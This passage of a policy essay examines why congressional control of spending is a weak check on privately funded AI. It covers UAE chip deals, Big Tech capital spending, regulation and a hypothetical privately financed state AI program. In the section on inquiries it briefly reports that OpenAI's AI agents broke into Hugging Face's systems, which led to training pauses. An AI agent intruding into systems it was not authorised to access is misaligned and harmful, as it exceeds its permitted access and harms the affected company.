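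The UAE had other arguments for getting the chips, which its officials had been requesting since the Biden administration. Its part in the war could plausibly explain the July rule, but not the first agreement, which came in May 2025, four months after Tahnoon's investment. Witkoff had pressed for that agreement while his family had a financial interest in World Liberty.

This money also differs from the Saudi payments to the Contras because it went to a family business, not to a program the president wanted to run. It therefore raises a different constitutional question, under the Foreign Emoluments Clause, which forbids federal officeholders to accept payments or gifts from foreign states without Congress's consent. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause covers a private investment like Tahnoon's. A shareholder of a competing company raised the issue in a lawsuit in October 2026, but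 no court had ruled on it by November.

In July 2026 Senate Democrats called on their committees to hold hearings. Warren is expected to take over the banking committee in January 2027, when she could call witnesses and demand documents herself.

### Tying the Gulf to American technology

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, argued that supplying allies with chips would strengthen America's technological lead. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs 2026) reports that the UAE's ambassador has described his country as fully committed to American technology. The campus does depend heavily on American suppliers. Nvidia makes the leading chips for training models, its American competitors need the same export approvals, and much of the software comes from OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle.

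Opponents fear that the technology will leak to China. Warren's July statement cites reported concerns about diversion but describes no particular case. The Commerce Department keeps an export officer in the UAE and says it works with local authorities to prevent smuggling. Its promise to maintain controls is less convincing because it has not published the security conditions that G42 must meet.

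G42 and Core42 will lose their exemption in April 2027 unless they become American companies or the Commerce Department approves them again. This deadline gives Washington its clearest leverage. The export specialists interviewed for EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) could not explain what becoming American would involve, and G42 declined to discuss it. It might mean only registering in an American state, or it might require Tahnoon to sell control. The department can decide which without a vote in Congress.

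## Why control of spending is a weak check on privately funded AI

The Gulf funds' investments are small compared with the spending of four American technology companies. Alphabet (which owns Google), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 on data centers and other long-lived assets. Congress votes on none of that money, though it does vote on the government's own AI budget. In the autumn of 2026 it was delaying the Pentagon's largest request yet for military AI.

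### Public and private spending compared

Charles Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) adds up the four companies' own forecasts of capital spending for the year. The total was at least $640 billion in January and had risen to $720–740 billion by late October. The companies spent over $210 billion between July and September, or about $2.3 billion a day.

Some of this money pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), an article on a Turkish investment site, lists buildings, power supplies, cooling and networks alongside chips in the AI portion. But the figure omits researchers' salaries and data centers that other companies own, including the Stargate sites in Texas.

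The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), an annual report to Congress, contains the fullest count of federal funding for AI research. For fiscal year 2026, the administration requested $1.83 billion for programs mainly about AI and $0.99 billion for the AI share of other computing research. Both sums include military research.

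Requests can be a poor guide to spending. *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, reports that the administration asked for $3.9 billion for the National Science Foundation in 2026 and Congress provided $8.75 billion. The 2025 total for AI research, $4.2 billion, is based on money Congress had voted.

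The request for military AI in fiscal year 2027 is much larger. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) requests $46 billion for computing infrastructure, $2.4 billion for a largely classified program called AI-Enabled Deterrence, and $0.5 billion for other AI projects. It requests another $53.6 billion for drones and defenses against them.

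| Public money | Amount | Status in November 2026 | The four companies' 2026 spending as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal AI research, fiscal 2025 | $4.2 billion | Estimate based on enacted budgets | About 175 |
| Federal AI research, fiscal 2026 | $2.8 billion | Original request | About 260 |
| Military AI, without drones, fiscal 2027 | $48.9 billion | Request, not approved | About 15 |

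The multiples use $730 billion, the middle of the companies' range. If only half of that pays for AI, the companies still outspend the 2026 research request by about 130 to 1. The military figure is the fairest comparison, because research grants differ from data centers and the Pentagon's money would mostly buy computing power.

### A plan that Congress could stop

The $48.9 billion was part of a $350 billion package that the administration wanted to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve spending by a simple majority. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called $350 billion the minimum. By then the House had passed a budget resolution that allowed $60 billion, mostly for munitions and the cost of current conflicts, and the Senate had stalled.

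In November Trump urged the Senate to act "IMMEDIATELY" on a $350 billion defense reconciliation bill, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Urges Senate To Move ‘Immediately’ On $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill*. But Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said the package was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

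Appropriators objected to the method as well as the amount. House appropriators called it "risky and uncoordinated" because recurring purchases would depend on a separate bill with its own timetable. The Senate committee proposed moving nearly $69 billion of the package into the ordinary annual bill, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that progress requires steady funding, not just "one-time infusions of cash." The administration wanted $102.5 billion for drones and AI alone, so even if the committee had given those programs the whole $69 billion, about a third of that request would have gone unfunded.

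Congress may still approve some of the AI plan, but it had held up a military program for months without passing a law against it, which is how the power of the purse is supposed to work. The companies' forecasts barely changed between July and October. Only Microsoft lowered its forecast, by $5 billion, which Fitzgerald attributes to late deliveries of computing capacity from other companies.

### Why refusals and riders miss private money

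An agency that Congress refuses to fund usually has to stop because it has no other lawful source of money, whereas a company can raise money from its customers, lenders and shareholders.

Riders have a similar limit. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), a draft of the 2027 bill, provides sums "out of any money in the Treasury" for a single fiscal year. A rider could stop the Pentagon from using that money to train a model for cyberattacks, but Alphabet could still train one with its own money, and the rider would normally expire with the bill. Reagan's officials claimed a similar gap in the Boland Amendments, but they had to find donors first, while AI companies already have the money.

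Congress also learns less about private programs than about those it funds. An agency's budget documents list its request beside its earlier funding, so outsiders can spot sudden changes. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported that a little-known office testing drones had requested $54.6 billion, up from $225.9 million the year before. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* reported that one line of the AI infrastructure request had received no money in the previous two years. The Pentagon's overview is detailed enough to list five fireboats for $273 million.

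Committees use such documents to question officials. House Science Committee staff (2026) prepared a briefing for a July budget hearing with Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. His office had requested $7.965 million for the year. The four companies spend that much in about five minutes, and no committee has to review their plans first.

Public accounts have their own failings. The Pentagon has just failed its ninth audit and does not expect to pass one until 2028. Listed companies publish results every quarter, and Fitzgerald takes his figures from them. Those results are written for investors, so they show how much a company spent and earned but seldom reveal which model a data center is training or what the model can do.

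Investors may be a stronger check than Congress for now. In the first nine months of 2026 the four companies spent $496.7 billion on property and equipment and took in $498 billion from their operations, so they can hardly expand further from current earnings. Alphabet raised $28.7 billion by borrowing and $12.4 billion by selling shares in the third quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026), and its share price fell about 11 percent after it announced its results. Somewhat like medieval kings whose wars cost more than their rents, the companies need outside money, but they have to satisfy lenders instead of Parliament.

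But lenders mainly want their money back, so they might finance a dangerous model if they expected large profits from it and refuse a safe one if they did not. They have not stopped the expansion, either. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that capital spending by the largest data center companies could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027.

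Private companies are generally free to spend their own money, and Congress does not vote on Amazon's warehouses. This is a good argument against having Congress approve these investments as long as the companies choose their own aims. It becomes less convincing as presidents use permits, export licenses and the threat of blacklisting to influence what the companies build.

### Where the purse still reaches

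Congress can set conditions on what the government buys. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, for instance, required the Pentagon to bar the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI from its systems and to write security requirements for its AI contractors. A company that dislikes such terms can give up the contract, and the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four leading developers were worth at most $800 million in total. Congress has even less money to withhold when a contract is priced at a dollar.

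This leverage would grow if Congress approved the $46 billion for infrastructure, because the Pentagon plans to spend some of it on facilities that contractors own and operate. Congress may therefore have to spend more on the companies to gain more influence over them through the budget.

Loans and investments stretch public money further. A 2025 law gave the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital up to $200 billion in lending authority, and the 2027 budget request includes $20 billion to cover the expected cost of the loans. Each dollar Congress appropriates could support up to ten dollars of lending. Congress can restrict who qualifies, but the office chooses the borrowers.

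The Pentagon also wants $1 billion to start a National Security Investment Fund, whose possible investments include AI hardware. It does not intend to ask for more in later years, because asset sales and investment returns would finance the fund. The CIA's insurance companies worked in much the same way. Congress would have most of its influence at the beginning, when it could refuse the money or require the fund to get its permission each year to spend.

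Tax breaks reach far more private spending than contracts do. The 2025 law also lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment such as servers in the first year. At the 21 percent corporate rate, a profitable company that buys $100 million of servers can cut that year's tax by $21 million, compared with about $4 million if it spreads the deduction over several years as usual. The company mostly gains time, since it would otherwise take the remaining deductions later, but having the cash early helps a business that is borrowing to build. Congress could limit the break to companies that accept outside safety tests, but it would need to pass a new law because the deduction continues without an annual vote.

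Congress can also cut or restrict the money for the salaries and offices of officials who try to steer the companies, but cuts can backfire. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's own center for testing AI models, had $11 million to spend, and the 2027 request would raise that to $28 million, according to NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026). If Congress refused the increase, no company would have to slow down, and the government would know less about what the companies were building.

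Congress has also considered using federal money to reduce oversight. A 2025 Senate bill would have required states to suspend their regulation of AI to receive a share of $500 million in new federal funds. AI companies would have benefited without taking any of the money. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

### Inquiries and regulation as substitutes

Legislatures also have powers that do not depend on public money. They can question executives, require companies to disclose information and prohibit dangerous conduct, even if a company has never had a government contract. In principle, these powers are better suited to private AI than control of spending is, but most attempts to use them are recent.

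In September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody has to reply to a senator's letter, but a committee can subpoena documents and witnesses, and the Senate can ask a court to enforce the subpoena. Hawley could use what he learns to argue for a law, but an inquiry cannot order OpenAI to withdraw a model or stop training one, and so far this one has not led to any limits on the company.

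He may not have much time, because Republicans will lose their chairmanships when Democrats take over in January. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that Democrats have promised intense scrutiny of the Pentagon's contracts and investments, which could bring more inquiries into AI companies that work for the military.

In November Trump directed federal contractors and subcontractors to notify and work with the White House when Congress asks for information about their work, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. The order could give the president's staff a role in what AI developers with federal contracts tell Congress, even though those contracts should make the companies easier for Congress to supervise.

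States have imposed duties on AI companies directly. California's law on frontier AI, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety rules and report serious incidents to the state. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. The law's most visible result so far is more disclosure. Anthropic published its compliance framework before the law took effect in January 2026.

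Illinois has chosen outside audits, which can show whether a company follows its published rules. These audits replace part of what a government auditor does. But GAO can compare an agency's spending with the purpose Congress chose, while a safety auditor has no such purpose to check against and may be testing a company against promises the company wrote itself.

The European Union has the strongest powers of the three. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, inspect the models, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. Alphabet now takes in about half a trillion dollars a year, so its maximum fine would be around $15 billion, or 7 to 8 percent of its planned capital spending for 2026.

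Those powers were less than four months old in late November, too new to judge how the Commission will use them. The EU's AI law also does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so an American company could train a model for the Pentagon alone without giving the Commission any right to inspect it.

Regulation can still give legislators better information than a budget vote does. Members who voted for the Manhattan Project's disguised appropriations learned almost nothing about the bomb, whereas a law can require companies to report a model's dangers in detail. A legislature can also apply the same safety rule to every developer, including those that sell nothing to the government.

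Control of spending is a weak check on privately funded AI mainly because a company's program continues when legislators do nothing, whereas an agency's annually funded program lapses. To stop the company, Congress must pass a law, which the president can veto, and an agency then needs money and staff to enforce it. Congress could reverse this default by forbidding companies to train the most powerful models without a license, but it has not done so.

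For now, AI companies decide when to stop. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and September 2026 after security incidents involving its AI agents. Its executives chose which work to suspend and when to resume it. No legislature voted on the pauses, and Congress could not have made them longer by withholding money.

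## Could private money pay for a state-directed AI program without a vote?

AI companies can pause training when they choose, and they can start it at a president's request. Suppose a president asks a company to train and run a frontier model that finds weaknesses in a rival's military networks, and Congress has appropriated nothing for it. With little or no new public money, the president would need someone to pay for the project and a way to keep the company working on it.

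Based on the figures available in late 2026, donors could not support a state-directed AI program for long, and outside investors would want income from it. A large AI company could pay for it with money it already has, especially if it could sell much the same model to other customers.

### What the model would cost

People usually quote the cost of an AI model's final training run, which produces the finished model. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates for the most expensive run to date. By July 2026 the estimate had reached hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023.

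Developers spend most of their research money before the final training run, on experiments and on models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, including about $500 million on final runs. The president would therefore save a lot of money by going to a company that has already done the experiments.

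If the state wants to use the model all year, the company also needs a data center to run it. *The finances of AI*, a collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt site at $38 billion. Epoch AI annualizes such costs by calculating the yearly payment that would repay investors, with a normal return, over the life of the equipment. For servers, that payment is about 24 cents for each dollar spent. With electricity, maintenance and other costs, the site costs about $8.5 billion a year, or $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

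A one-gigawatt site would probably be enough. A hundred-day training run on the whole site would account for about $2.3 billion of the annual cost, more than any run on Poleg's chart. The company could use the model for the rest of the year. Researchers' pay is extra. A 2024 Epoch AI study found that staff made up 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing a model. Adding staff costs in that proportion to the site's $7 billion to $13 billion gives a total of roughly $10 billion to $25 billion a year. The upper figure is probably too high, because a company does not need more researchers just to keep a model running.

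A separate laboratory would cost much more. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company's operating expenses were $17.5 billion that quarter, or about $70 billion a year at that rate. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, considered a still larger national project, which they assumed would take the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon program did at their peaks.

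| What the money would buy | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One final training run | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Estimates to July 2026, from Poleg |
| A one-gigawatt data center | $7–13 billion a year | Cost model from Epoch AI |
| The president's program | About $10–25 billion a year | The data center plus staff |
| A whole frontier laboratory | About $70 billion a year | Anthropic's third quarter of 2026, from Nolan |
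| A national project | $122–244 billion a year | Peak shares of the economy, from Berg and Ho |

The Manhattan Project cost about $36 billion, adjusted for inflation, according to TechRadar (2026). The president's program could cost that much within four years.

### What Dimona's donors could buy today

Donors reportedly gave about $40 million for the Dimona reactor around 1960. American consumer prices have risen roughly elevenfold since then, so the donations would be worth about $450 million today. That might pay for one final training run. It would fund the one-gigawatt site for less than three weeks, or cover Anthropic's expenses for about two and a half days.

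Twenty-five donors would have to give $400 million each to raise $10 billion, then do it again the next year. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, note that a frontier model loses its value within months as newer ones appear. A reactor, by contrast, lasts for decades. Some of today's billionaires could each fund the program alone for a few years, as Alfred Loomis paid for his own radar, but a president would then depend on one person's willingness to keep paying.

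Donors could do more for a government willing to lag behind the frontier. Denain and Wu report that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent $141 million and $216 million on research computing over about a year. Dimona's donors could have paid either amount twice. Companies behind the frontier may save money by learning from the leaders' experiments, although the evidence from these two is mixed. A lagging model might be good enough to sort intercepted messages, but it would be less useful against a rival that used better models to guard its networks.

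### Who would repay investors

Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 billion a year includes the investors' return, so the site would have to earn roughly that much. The money would most likely come from ordinary customers. A model that finds weaknesses in a rival's networks can also find them in a bank's, and the company can sell that service openly. The state's version might need only a little extra training. But investors could not recover their money this way if the model had no commercial use, for instance because it was trained on secret intelligence to predict what one foreign government would do.

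Officials could offer to buy the model later. A binding promise to do so would need an appropriation, and lenders would put little value on an unwritten promise from a president whose term was ending. Officials could also repay the company with favors that cost the Treasury almost nothing, such as export licenses. But the next president could withdraw them, so they are poor security for a data center that takes years to pay off.

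A foreign government might fund the program in exchange for something other than profit, such as the lower tariffs that Japan received or the chips that went to the United Arab Emirates. The president would then not need the legislature to pay for the program, but would owe something to a foreign state.

Raising a new fund for this purpose would be difficult in the autumn of 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026) reported that investors had begun to doubt whether AI spending would earn enough money soon enough. Some had cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, even though Anthropic, unlike a new fund, already had customers.

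### Money the companies already have

A president would not need a new fund if a company agreed to redirect its existing money. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to Nolan. The first year of the program would use between 7 and 17 percent of that amount.

The company could also redirect its chips. Berg and Ho estimate that putting the country's AI computing under one organization would give the largest project four or five times as much computing power and move development forward by about a year, even without much other help. Their estimate is for a national project rather than a secret one, but it suggests that control of existing chips can matter as much as new money. Other organizations could also supply computing power, since most of what is used for AI is probably held outside the leading developers,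 according to Epoch AI.

Chips redirected to a state program would stop serving paying customers. In the third quarter Anthropic earned about $1.70 in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing, so the lost sales could exceed the cost of the chips. The loss would be smaller if the company took the chips from its own research. Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on computing. These commitments reduce the cash it can spare, but they will also give it much new capacity that a president might want to use.

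Using existing data centers would also be easier to hide than building new ones. Epoch AI tracks data center construction through satellite images and permits, but satellite images cannot show which model a finished site is training. Far fewer people would have to keep the secret than in the Manhattan Project. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, and its model Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to its code, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

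The accounts would be harder to manage. An extra $10 billion a year would be about a seventh of Anthropic's costs, and its auditors and shareholders would ask about it. Alphabet or Amazon could absorb the same sum more easily. US securities law also has a national security exception, 15 U.S.C. § 78m(b)(3), which exempts a company from certain record-keeping rules for work done under a written directive from the head of a responsible agency. The agency must send the congressional intelligence committees an annual summary of these directives, so a president who used the exception would give Congress a clue.

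### What would hold the company to the task

Oliver North could direct the Enterprise because he found its money and approved its larger purchases. A president who asks a rich AI company for help has neither source of control, because the company pays for everything and can stop paying.

The company's leaders might agree with the aim. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in early 2026 that it had long seemed to him that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", as quoted in Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. But executives leave, and their boards answer to shareholders. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* warns that quarterly targets and spending commitments would make it hard for a listed company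 to pause for safety. The same pressures would make it hard to continue a costly task for the state.

Threats can change a company's behavior, but they are a poor way to run a program. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic and still did not get the terms it wanted. The head of Palantir, a software company that works for the military, has warned AI developers that refusing to help the armed forces could lead to nationalization. A company might accept a task out of that fear, but the government would still have to tell its engineers what to build, and a reluctant company could do the work slowly or badly.

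Officials would have more control if the company needed something from them every day. The model in this example would probably need secret information about the rival's networks, and only the government could test whether the model worked. Officials could use that dependence to set the goals and judge the results without paying for anything, but they could not force the company to keep assigning chips to the work.

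A no-cost contract would bind the company more firmly, though GAO has not decided whether agencies can use one for work central to their missions. The contract would also create a record that an inspector general or a congressional committee could find. A president who wanted to avoid that record would have to rely more on the company's goodwill.

### Where the program would meet Congress

No state-directed program could avoid public money entirely, because the president and the officials who direct it draw public salaries. How much more public money it needs depends on how much the company does for itself.

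| Point of contact | When it needs public money or a statute | How the program might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Officials work on it, or company engineers work for an agency without pay | Use officials whose salaries Congress has already voted, and keep the engineers inside the company |
| Secure sites | The government guards a site, provides secure rooms or vets employees | The company pays for its own security |
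| Purchases | An agency buys the model or computing time | The company charges nothing |
| Guarantees | The government promises to cover a loan | Another company gives the guarantee |
| Gifts | An agency accepts money, equipment or the model itself | The company keeps and runs the model |

Security is the hardest of these to leave to the company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argues in "The Project," chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*, that a private company probably cannot protect its models from determined Chinese spies without extensive help from American intelligence agencies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project using existing suppliers could install Chinese components designed for surveillance or sabotage, and that moving production to the United States would take years. If these arguments are right, a program that relied on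 private security might lose its model to the rival it was meant to be used against.

Public spending on guards or background checks might not alert Congress. The sums would be small compared with the cost of the chips, and agencies could probably pay them from broad security budgets that Congress had already approved.

If the company ran the model itself to avoid giving it to an agency, it would face a different legal problem, because US law (18 U.S.C. § 1030) makes it a crime to break into computers without authority. The law exempts the lawful work of intelligence agencies, but a company acting alone could not easily claim that exemption. It could search for weaknesses in copies of the software in its own laboratory, but it would probably need an agency's backing before it accessed the rival's machines.

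If an agency took part, the reporting laws would apply, including the rule that a covert action needs a written finding. The definition of covert action excludes work done mainly to gather intelligence, so the president might argue that searching for weaknesses needs no finding. The president would still have to keep the committees informed of intelligence activities under 50 U.S.C. § 3091, but neither that provision nor the finding rule gives Congress a vote on the money.

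A modest program could therefore go furthest without a vote. A company would adapt a model it already sells, use its own chips, and share the results with a few officials. A program with its own data center, government guards and no paying customers would soon need large sums from Congress or a foreign backer.

### Proposals for a government-led AI project

Most writers on a national AI project have assumed it would be publicly funded. In 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that the leading laboratories would "voluntarily" merge and that "Congress will appropriate trillions for chips and power". He expected a project to be under way by about 2027 or 2028, perhaps as a joint venture between the government, AI developers and cloud companies. He compared this arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing.

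Aschenbrenner wanted Congress involved partly because of the cost and partly as a check on the project, and he suggested that the Senate confirm its most important officials. In a footnote he wrote that Congress had not known about the Manhattan Project and that "We probably shouldn't repeat that here". A few congressional leaders did know, because they arranged the money.

According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his predictions, by May 2026 the merger had not happened and Congress had not appropriated the trillions he predicted, though some of his deadlines have not yet passed. Private investors have supplied money on the scale he imagined. Epoch AI reports that capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year. A government that wanted such a project now would therefore need an appropriation less than he expected.

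In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress "establish and fund" a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Berg and Ho then estimated that such a project could train a model with about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4 by the end of 2027. They assumed the money and political support would be available, and they did not specify how secret the project would be or how much it would rely on private companies.

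Schneier and Sanders proposed in August 2026 that the government take over OpenAI and Anthropic if the companies fail in the financial markets. Research would move to public laboratories, with Congress overseeing them. Local or regional bodies would run the data centers like water or electricity utilities and charge for their use. The fees would let the data centers cover some of their costs without an annual vote.

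The research side would still be expensive. Schneier and Sanders note that Congress manages about $200 billion a year in research and development. Anthropic's expenses are running at about $70 billion a year. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's 2025 costs as $34 billion, based on accounts that a journalist made public. Together, the two companies' costs equal about half of the federal research total, though a public laboratory would pay lower salaries and could recover some computing costs from users.

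Critics have objected to government control itself. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, sees the proposals as the latest in a long series of demands for political control of new technology. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy. The comparison is certainly misleading about funding, because the Army needed appropriations to build its bomb factories, whereas AI companies have already built much of what a government project would use.

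None of these writers describes an existing secret program in which a government directs a frontier AI model and private money pays for it, and neither do the company filings, court rulings and news reports on the AI cases discussed earlier. This is only weak evidence that no such program exists, because few of the people behind these sources were looking for one, and a secret program can stay hidden for decades, as Crypto AG's did for almost fifty years.
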